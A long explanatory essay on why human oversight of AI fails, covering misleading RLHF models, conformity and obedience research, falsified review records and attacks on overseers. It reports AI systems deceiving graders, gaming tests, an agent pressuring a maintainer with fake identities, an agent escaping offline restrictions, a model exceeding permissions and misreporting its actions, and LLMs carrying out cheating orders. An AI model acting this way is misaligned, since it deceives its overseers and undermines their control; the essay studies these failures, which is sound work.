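Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers that scored well on automatic systems imitating human judgments, and programs that passed two simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes and could run tests.

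| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored by a system trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scored by a system trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed, but the judges' hit rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row. On the programming task, people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them more, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass every test the judges thought of while failing most of the full set.

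Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious flaws in the original study's training. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the scoring system wasn't given the passages. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human judges. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with roughly 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

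The critique undermines the claim that standard training produces this effect, but not the measurements of the judges, who did approve many more wrong answers from the trained models. The likely cause also fits the theory, since a model that can't get a good grade by being right will learn to give answers that look right. Developers can avoid cutting passages short, but a model faces much the same problem when a task is too hard for it and the grader can't check the result.

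Bad grades are hard to detect afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between pieces of text, then secretly swapped their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the labels used to train scoring systems. The training signal was fairly robust, halving only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the usual accuracy check barely changed as the signal weakened. With half of the labels corrupted, picking answers by score was no better than picking at random, even though the scores kept rising.

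Debate might improve the grades themselves. Carro and colleagues describe three experiments that trained AI systems to debate. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that this training made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues found that it improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training leads to less gaming of the grades than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. The judges in the two 2026 experiments were AI models, and AI and human judges react differently to debate. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

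## Backing down from a correct judgement

Backing down means abandoning a correct objection under pressure, with no new evidence that justifies the change of mind. Suppose a reviewer decides that an AI agent's change to a payment system is unsafe, but approves it after a manager says the release is already late. The reviewer noticed the fault and judged it correctly, but failed to act on that judgement. If a test result had answered the objection, withdrawing it would have been the right decision.

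### Telling it apart from a change of mind

Giving way to pressure and being persuaded can look identical in a single case, because people who give way often say they were persuaded. Researchers can separate the two more easily over many cases by holding the evidence fixed, applying the same pressure to every judgement, and comparing how often right judgements turn wrong with how often wrong ones turn right.

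Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects 100 pieces of AI work and is right about 80 of them. A manager then asks "Are you sure?" about every one and adds nothing else. With invented figures, two reviewers might respond like this:

| Reviewer | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the question | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 |
| Uses it to look again | 4 of 80 (5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84 |

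The first reviewer changes one answer in five whether or not it was right. If s is the share of judgements that were right at first, a the share of those that turn wrong, and b the share of wrong ones that turn right, accuracy improves only when

b ÷ a > s ÷ (1 − s)

If a reviewer starts at 80% accuracy, pressure to reconsider improves that accuracy only if wrong judgements are more than four times as likely to change as right ones. Pressure applied to right and wrong judgements alike therefore does the most damage to the best overseers, because more of their judgements are right.

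The dermatologists in the skin-lesion study come close to the first pattern, since they gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI disagreed and corrected only 10% of their wrong ones. But nobody pressed them, and an AI's verdict is itself a kind of evidence, so this looks more like difficulty telling when the AI was right than like backing down. Most of the classic experiments on pressure push people who are right towards a wrong answer and seldom push anyone the other way, so they measure how often people yield but not whether they yield more readily to a right answer than to a wrong one.

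### Authority

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version, 26 of 40 people continued to 450 volts. When teachers could hear the learner scream from the next room, 25 of 40 still did, about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the procedure.

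Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the final shock.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Screams from the next room (the usual comparison) | 25 of 40 |
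| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so small differences mean little, but these are large, and the pooled analysis supports them. Fellow teachers who refused made a reliable difference, but those who urged the participant on did not. In another version, Milgram had the experimenter tell participants to stop while the learner asked them to continue. All 20 stopped. They may have wanted to stop anyway, but the result is at least consistent with people following the experimenter whether told to continue or to stop.

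The top row of the table is the most worrying for oversight, because an overseer who approves an agent's action is also one step away from the act and seldom sees the person it harms. But an overseer's manager is often in another building, and Milgram's participants refused much more often when the experimenter was not in the room.

Critics question how Milgram ran and presented his experiments, and whether participants believed the shocks were real. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) cites archival evidence that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, and that his film played up obedience and played down resistance. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and reports that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks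 on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

Belief may not explain much of the obedience, however. Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* describes a reanalysis of Milgram's data in which obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. This is compatible with believers having shocked consistently less, but only by a little. People who had gone to 450 volts also had a good reason to say afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real. The article also counts 20 replications around the world, which followed the original with varying closeness.

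A newer criticism is that the obedient participants often didn't follow the experiment's procedure. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recorded sessions. Each shock was supposed to follow a five-step routine. Obedient participants broke the routine in 48.4% of their sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Participants who later refused to continue broke it in 30.6% of theirs.

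Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting had collapsed and that participants were caught in something closer to coercion than willing obedience. The comparison between obedient participants and refusers is weaker than it looks. Everyone broke the rules more as the protests grew louder, and the refusers' figures stop when they quit, so they include less of the period with the loudest protests. But the obedient participants did keep pressing the lever after they had stopped properly doing the task that was supposed to justify it. An overseer can likewise keep signing approvals long after they have stopped doing the checks that gave those approvals meaning.

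Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) review explanations of obedience, including a social norm against suddenly and openly defying someone in charge. People expect others to dislike them if they break it. That would help explain why two refusing peers had such an effect, since the peers had already broken the norm. A single example may not be enough. In a later replication quoted by Econlib (2017), participants who first saw one person refuse, with no apparent bad consequences, were no less obedient.

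### The group

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s tested conformity without an authority figure or moral stakes. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, a task people almost never get wrong alone. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials. The average across 44 close replications was 25%.

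Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, each seated among five confederates. The error rate was 33%. On political questions, which have no correct answer, 38% of answers went along with the group. Overseers also face many questions with no correct answer, such as whether an agent was fair to refuse a loan.

Conforming in this experiment isn't obviously irrational. Agreement among five people who seem honest is normally good evidence, so someone who doubts their own eyesight in that situation may be reasoning quite well. Paying people for right answers helps to separate those who doubted themselves from those who were just being polite. When Franzen and Mader did this, the error rate fell from 33% to 25%, so roughly a quarter of the errors came from people who could answer correctly and did so when paid to.

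The effect of money seems to reverse on harder tasks. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, with 90 participants, in which payment halved conformity when the task was easy and raised it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, and other studies of incentives disagree, but the pattern makes sense because people who care about being right and can't tell for themselves will rely on others. Reviewing a long AI-written program is a difficult task, so rewarding reviewers for accuracy could make them defer more to confident colleagues.

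People also differ widely in how often they conform. Lönnqvist puts the average conformity rate at about 32% and complains that textbooks neglect the other 68% of answers, which were independent. About three-quarters of participants conformed at least once. If everyone had yielded at random 32% of the time, about 99% would have done so at least once over Asch's 12 critical trials. About a quarter never did, so some people are much harder to sway than others. They are hard to identify in advance. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness was convincingly related to conformity.

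An ally helps far more than any of the traits measured. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), participants made errors only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answer. *Key Study* (Themantic Education, 2016) reports that errors rose when this partner left the room for an appointment, and rose more when the partner went over to the majority. For an overseer, a colleague who agrees and later recants could therefore do more harm than one who is away. Having an ally doesn't guarantee that the right side wins. In the panels of identical AI judges described earlier, minority members who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong.

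### The machine

Milgram's and Asch's participants gave way to people. Whether people would also give way to a machine was a niche question until recently, and the early experiments used robots. In 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked 27 people to rename computer files, a very tedious job. Either a human or a small humanoid robot supervised them and prodded them to continue whenever they tried to stop. About 86% of those with the human supervisor kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot.

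People can also find it hard to stop a machine. In a 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues, 85 people talked with a robot and could then switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on, and 13 of those did. This shows reluctance, but the 13 did not back down from a correct judgement, because the researchers had given them a choice and no reason to think the robot was doing harm. In a comparable test of oversight, researchers would tell people that a system is misbehaving, make it their job to stop it, and then have it plead to stay on.

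Today's systems can argue, not just plead. The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues provides the strongest recent evidence and comes closest in this literature to the two-way test. Without feedback, people yielded about as readily to the assistant that was always wrong as to the one that was always right.

Participants who were persuaded were partly responding legitimately to reasons rather than backing down, since an argument can contain real evidence and a listener can't always check it. But the flattery that accompanied successful persuasion is not evidence about a question of logic or probability. The experiment was also a mild version of the problem overseers face, because the conversations were short and participants lost nothing by keeping their original answers.

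AI systems have also begun to pressure people without being told to. Milli Chronicle (2026) covers incidents from ordinary use, including attempts to influence or pressure users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused.

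Fake identities let one AI agent create the kind of group pressure that Asch staged in his experiments. An agent can open as many accounts as the platform allows, so several accounts that agree may not belong to several people. Unlike Asch's participants, a maintainer can refuse without explaining why, and refusing does the project almost no harm. An employee who wants to stop a company's own system rarely has that advantage.

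### The organisation

Overseers inside a company often face pressure to back down even when no one pushes them to, because every objection slows the work that the organisation measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that developers of agents mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

Blame pushes in the same direction. Let r be the chance that an objection is right, M the cost of letting a real fault through, and B the cost of holding up sound work. It is worth insisting on the objection when

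r > B ÷ (B + M)

If a harmful action is 100 times as bad for the company as a needless delay, the company should want its overseers to insist whenever r is above about 1%. An overseer has less reason to insist, because they would be the obvious person to blame for a delay but would share responsibility for an accident with the developers, the managers and everyone else who signed. If the overseer expects only five times as much blame for an accident as for a delay, insisting is in their interest only when r is above about 17%.

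For the overseer in the running example, a typical flag has about a 4% chance of being right. The company would want every flag upheld, but an overseer acting sensibly on the personal consequences would drop every flag that looks typical. A manager who complains that 96% of the flags are false would be right, which makes the pressure hard to resist. The overseer's retreat is also hard to spot afterwards, because each withdrawn objection was probably mistaken and the damage comes from the few that weren't. Some people in this position go further and write a false report to please their superiors, but that is a matter of honesty.

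Stopping an AI can be slow even when everyone agrees that it is necessary. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Some of that time may reasonably have gone on confirming what had happened, but an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours.

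OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. According to its *Path to Astra*, it had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and held back some larger runs for longer while it set higher safety requirements. The largest run restarted on 28 August. The new halt came at an awkward moment because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

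The clearest case of standing firm came a month later, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, having planned to release it in October. In the company's tests, the model exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The model had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which is what customers want from an agent. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal broke the story.

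This is decent evidence that a safety team can get a launch held back. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because outsiders hear about a flagship model that doesn't appear but seldom about a doubt that somebody raised and then dropped. The safety team also had allies, in Asch's terms, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for a slower pace of development earlier that month.

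Critics cite Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. The policy, first published in 2023, tied each level of AI capability to required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the old version included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The third version dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds non-binding public safety goals on which the company will grade itself, and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

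Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Semafor also quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

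The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any lab worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Such a commitment is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult.

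Whether Anthropic backed down depends on which judgement it had made in 2023. If the judgement was that a developer should not go on training a model it can't make safe, then none of the three reasons is relevant, because ambiguous tests, a hostile government and a fast competitor don't make a model safer. If the judgement was that a pause by Anthropic would reduce the danger, then the reasons are relevant, because a pause that rivals ignore might achieve little. Anthropic says it originally hoped that other companies and governments would follow, which gives some support to the second reading, but the employees on LessWrong seem to have been promising the first.

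## Overseers who are themselves dishonest

An overseer who backs down can still write an honest record, such as "objection withdrawn at the manager's request". Other overseers record checks they never made. Managers, auditors and regulators rarely watch oversight happen and judge it mostly by its records, so a false record both hides a missed check and leads them to believe that the oversight works.

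### Four histories behind one entry

Suppose a reviewer has to approve every change that an AI agent makes to a company's software, and the entry for a faulty change is "approved". Any of these could have happened:

| Case | What the reviewer did | What the reviewer believes about the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about a check | Skipped it and recorded it so that others would think it had happened | It is false |
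| Signing without checking | Clicked from habit, without reading | Often nothing definite |
| Sincere error | Checked badly, or misremembers having checked | It is true |
| Concealing a later discovery | Checked honestly, found the fault weeks afterwards and kept quiet | It was honest once and now misleads people |

The entry alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and questioning the reviewer may not help. Pilots who remember warning signs that never appeared or programmers who feel sure of code they tested badly will give false accounts in good faith.

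Unread approvals are the hardest to classify, because only a statement can be a lie and a click may not be a statement. In many coding tools the button only gives permission, so someone who allows a command without reading it may be careless but has claimed nothing. If the company has a rule that "approved" means "I have read this and found no fault", a reviewer who knows the rule and approves without reading is lying. Without such a rule, a reviewer who knows that colleagues take the click as proof of a check, and counts on that, is deceiving them without lying. A tired reviewer on the eightieth request may not be thinking about what anyone will conclude. That approval isn't a lie, but it would be a lie for the same reviewer to later sign a statement that they read every request.

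People disagree about what their signature means. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires staff at power plants to walk regular rounds and log the state of the equipment. Its *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993) reports that some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. An operator who believed this and signed for a colleague's round made a false record without lying.

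### How honest people are when lying pays

Researchers usually measure honesty by letting people lie without any risk of being caught. In the die-roll method, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied. But if everyone in a large group reported honestly, each number would make up about a sixth of the reports, so researchers can detect lying in the group from an excess of high numbers.

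Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this type, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They scored reports on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what it would earn if everyone claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes 500-fold, to as much as $50, made almost no difference, and people who reported repeatedly did not become less honest.

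Many people are still somewhat dishonest. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments of four types. In die-roll tasks that paid a dollar a point, the average claim was equivalent to $4.24, against $3.50 for honest reporting. They estimate that up to 52% of people lied, based on how few reported rolling a one. If 8% of a group report a one when about 17% should have rolled one, then about half of those who rolled a one must have lied. People who roll a one have the most to gain from lying, so the figure probably overstates lying in the group as a whole.

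The lies were often modest. Abeler and colleagues found that people over-reported the second-highest number as well as the highest. In tasks where people reported how many puzzles they had solved, 48% lied, but on average participants falsely claimed only 17% of the puzzles they had failed to solve. If overseers behave similarly, they will exaggerate their work more often than they invent it. For example, a reviewer might read four of ten files and record a full review.

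These estimates are rough. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures. They also found that about 26% of people lied outside the laboratory, compared with 49% inside it, although the tasks differed too.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people are honest. People exaggerated less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result. When the chance of drawing the better-paid result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. The explanation that best fitted all the results was that people want to be honest and also want others to think they are. A lie does less harm to a person's reputation when most people who make the same claim are probably telling the truth.

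Dishonest reviewers are harder to detect when the system they oversee is reliable. When 99 outputs in 100 are sound, an honest reviewer would nearly always write "checked, no fault found", so that is also the lie least likely to raise suspicion.

### Getting a machine to cheat

An overseer who would not write a false record might still let an AI produce one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how people behave when they can use a machine to lie for them. It comprised 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants in total according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

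In the first main study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others used a simple program, which they controlled in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
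| The participant | Reporting every roll correctly | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Telling it to report each number as rolled | about 75% |
| A program trained by example | Choosing the accurate set of past reports over two inflated ones | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Setting a seven-position dial to "maximize accuracy", not towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three program groups could either use the program or report the rolls themselves. About half used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

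The 95% honesty rate is unusually high for a die-roll experiment, probably because the rolls appeared on a screen and participants could guess that the researchers knew them. The 15% rate is partly a product of the dial, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest and random choice would have produced 14%. The choices don't appear to have been random, though. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute, compared with the sixth expected by chance. The pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported totals instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

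Some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating. The dial let them ask for a bit more profit and leave the program to work out how, whereas cheating through explicit rules meant typing that a two should become a five. The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite, who wasn't involved in the study, suggests in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that nudging someone towards a lie does less damage to one's self-image than asking for it outright.

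In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. Some asked bluntly, while others hinted, like the participant quoted in Scientific American who wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a similar study about tax, they asked the machine for slightly more, intending it to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. The way people gave instructions therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether a machine received them.

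The agents themselves differed greatly. These are the shares that carried out an order to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income, with the tax going to the Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

The human agents refused even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. On the die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. General reminders about fairness had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's request that forbade misreporting in that task, which a user who wants to cheat won't add. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. That wouldn't change the results on people's honesty, because the programs in the first two studies weren't language models.

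A vague instruction can therefore give an overseer a dishonest result that they never asked for. Suppose a manager has 400 AI decisions to review and tells an AI assistant to "get the queue cleared by five". The assistant marks them all as reviewed without reviewing them, and adds plausible notes. The manager has 400 false records without having lied, and may choose not to check them. A manager who wanted false records used to need a subordinate willing to write them, and most of the human agents in these experiments refused.

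In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest one if it was a machine. A company comparing automated reviewers could similarly choose the one that objects least, perhaps reasoning that the others raise too many false alarms.

These experiments involved small sums and no safety work, and nobody has repeated them with overseers. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them behave better in a game about a shared danger. However, the paper also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. Overseers who submit their reports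 to software, and don't expect a person to read them, may also feel freer to cheat.

### Safety rounds that nobody made

Official investigations show that overseers sometimes falsify checks in jobs where lives are at stake. The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) describes how, on 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's inspection log with the records of the plant's card-operated doors. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against areas he had never entered. Similar comparisons exposed false entries at two other plants, Millstone and Oyster Creek, but none at Haddam Neck. At a fifth plant, Vogtle in Georgia, two technicians had skipped part of a test procedure and made up the data.

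The NRC then had inspectors look into the problem nationwide, and at about 30 sites at least one log entry disagreed with the door records. That isn't a rate of lying, because the companies checked very different numbers of entries and some of the mismatches came from misunderstandings. Inspectors also found reasons for the false entries other than laziness. Operators who had to make several rounds in a shift often did the first one properly and the second much less so. At one plant nobody could have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. A manager who sets an impossible schedule and then requires a signed log is in effect asking for false entries, as with the dial.

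Door records can prove that an operator stayed out of a room, but not that an operator who went in looked at anything. A careless round therefore leaves the same record as a careful one. Software that logs whether a reviewer opened a file has the same limit.

Penalties and warnings did not end the practice. In 2016 at least 13 operators at Vogtle recorded rounds that they hadn't completed, over about three months, and the NRC (2018) proposed a $145,000 penalty for the company. The NRC found no actual safety consequences and knew of no equipment problem that the operators had missed. This is to be expected when faults are rare, and it helps explain why people keep skipping rounds, since each one skipped without harm makes the next seem more pointless.

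Sometimes a missing check does matter. The financier Jeffrey Epstein died by suicide in a New York federal jail in August 2019. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) found that staff, who were supposed to walk past the cells every 30 minutes, made no rounds after about 10:40 p.m. and did not find him until about 6:30 the next morning. They had filled in forms for rounds and prisoner counts that never took place. Nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording, so there was less independent evidence than at Seabrook. Prosecutors charged two employees but dropped the charges after the two met the terms of an agreement. Other employees had falsified records on earlier dates, which suggests the practice was already well established. The inspector general also blamed long-standing problems such as staff shortages.

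### Bribery, coercion and impersonation

The operators and jail staff mainly saved themselves work, but an outsider may also want an overseer to fail. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analysed human oversight as a target for attack, as security engineers do with software. They start from four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need to understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and intend to do the job properly. Each form of corruption undermines different conditions.

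- Bribery replaces the overseer's intentions with the briber's.
- Coercion takes away control. A threatened overseer may still want to stop the system.
- Impersonation bypasses the overseer. An attacker who has stolen the overseer's login can approve actions in their name, and the real overseer may know nothing about it.

The log shows a normal approval in all three cases, and an attacker or corrupt overseer who can edit the log can hide the approval too. An honest overseer could be accused over an approval that someone else made.

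Ditz and colleagues name criminals, hostile governments and AI systems as possible attackers. An AI agent with access to an overseer's login could approve its own actions. The agent that pressed a software maintainer in July 2026 took a less direct approach. It used fake identities to pose as outsiders, and still needed the maintainer to agree.

Their analysis identifies possible attacks but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Even rare corruption can be serious, because the attacker chooses the case. Suppose an overseer stops 90% of faults and takes one bribe in a career. Their average barely changes, but they are certain to approve the action the briber cares about. Honesty experiments offer little reassurance, because they show that people resist lying for up to $50, and a criminal who wants one dangerous action approved could offer thousands of times as much.

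### When overseers have a reason to lie

There is good reason to expect most records to be honest. Most overseers earn the same salary whether they approve an output or reject it, and the experiments suggest that most people dislike lying even when it pays. But this is a weaker reason to trust any particular record, because skipping a check saves effort, and that alone was apparently enough motive in the nuclear plants.

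Let c be the effort that a check costs the reviewer, p the chance that the output has a fault, L what the reviewer loses if someone discovers the missing check, and k the reviewer's own discomfort at lying. If a skipped check comes to light only when a fault gets through, then skipping it and signing pays when

c > p × L + k

Suppose again that a check takes $5 worth of effort, and that a reviewer who falsely claims to have done it loses $20,000 if the output is faulty. If 1 output in 100 is faulty, the expected penalty for lying is $200, far more than the effort saved. If 1 in 10,000 is faulty, the expected penalty is $2, less than the effort saved, and only the reviewer's dislike of lying keeps the record accurate. The incentive to lie therefore grows as the AI becomes more reliable, even if reviewers become no greedier.

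For most people k is clearly above zero, and the die-roll studies suggest that it doesn't fall with repetition, at least within one experiment. It is lower when the lie is vague, when what it claims is probably true anyway, and when a machine tells it. A review process with one-click approval, a very reliable AI and an assistant that writes the notes meets all three conditions.

Other motives for dishonesty depend on how an organisation treats its overseers. Quotas make honest reviewers look slow beside colleagues who skip checks. Bonuses for finding faults tempt reviewers to invent them, and blame for delays tempts them to record doubts as resolved when they aren't.

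Reviewers can be tempted to conceal a fault they find later even without these pressures. A reviewer who discovers in March that a change they approved in January is dangerous has not yet been dishonest, but reporting it means admitting the mistake, and often nobody else knows. Protecting their reputation or job is a much stronger motive than saving the effort of one check. The die-roll experiments are weak evidence about this choice, because they pay people to make a false report and don't test whether people will volunteer a true one that harms them.

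## Making reliable oversight out of unreliable people

The case against relying on human overseers has three premises. Faults in AI systems are rare and may be hidden, people miss such faults, and no affordable arrangement of people and tools fixes this. The evidence for the first two is fairly strong. But most of the experiments tested one person with little help, and organisations seldom have to rely on one person working that way. They can add a second reviewer, plant test faults, ask for fewer decisions or let software do some of the checking.

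### Adding reviewers

Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of faults. If an equally good colleague checks the same work, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

Independence means that a fault one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other, which is often untrue. In the billing task from *Looks Fine to Me*, a programmer who never thought of testing a refund would miss the defect, and so would a colleague with the same habits. Suppose that 30% of faults are invisible to everyone with a certain training. A reviewer who misses 40% overall then misses one in seven of the visible faults (0.1 ÷ 0.7), and n reviewers together miss

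0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)ⁿ

| Reviewers | Missed, if misses are independent | Missed, if 30% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second helps a little and adding more hardly helps at all. One reviewer with different knowledge or evidence would do more good than any number of similar ones. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If either of two reviewers can stop the work and each wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs, together they stop about 4% of sound outputs.

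How often reviewers miss the same things seems to depend on the task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier research in which pairs who searched the same images for rare targets missed as many as their better member did alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found much less overlap. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs who searched one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71%. Their members individually found 50% and 46%, so independent misses would have given about 73%. The pairs probably did well because every letter was visible enough for several participants to find it. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

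### Leaving it to the other person

Reviewers may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it occurs even when people pull on a rope together. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined result was no better than that of one person working alone.

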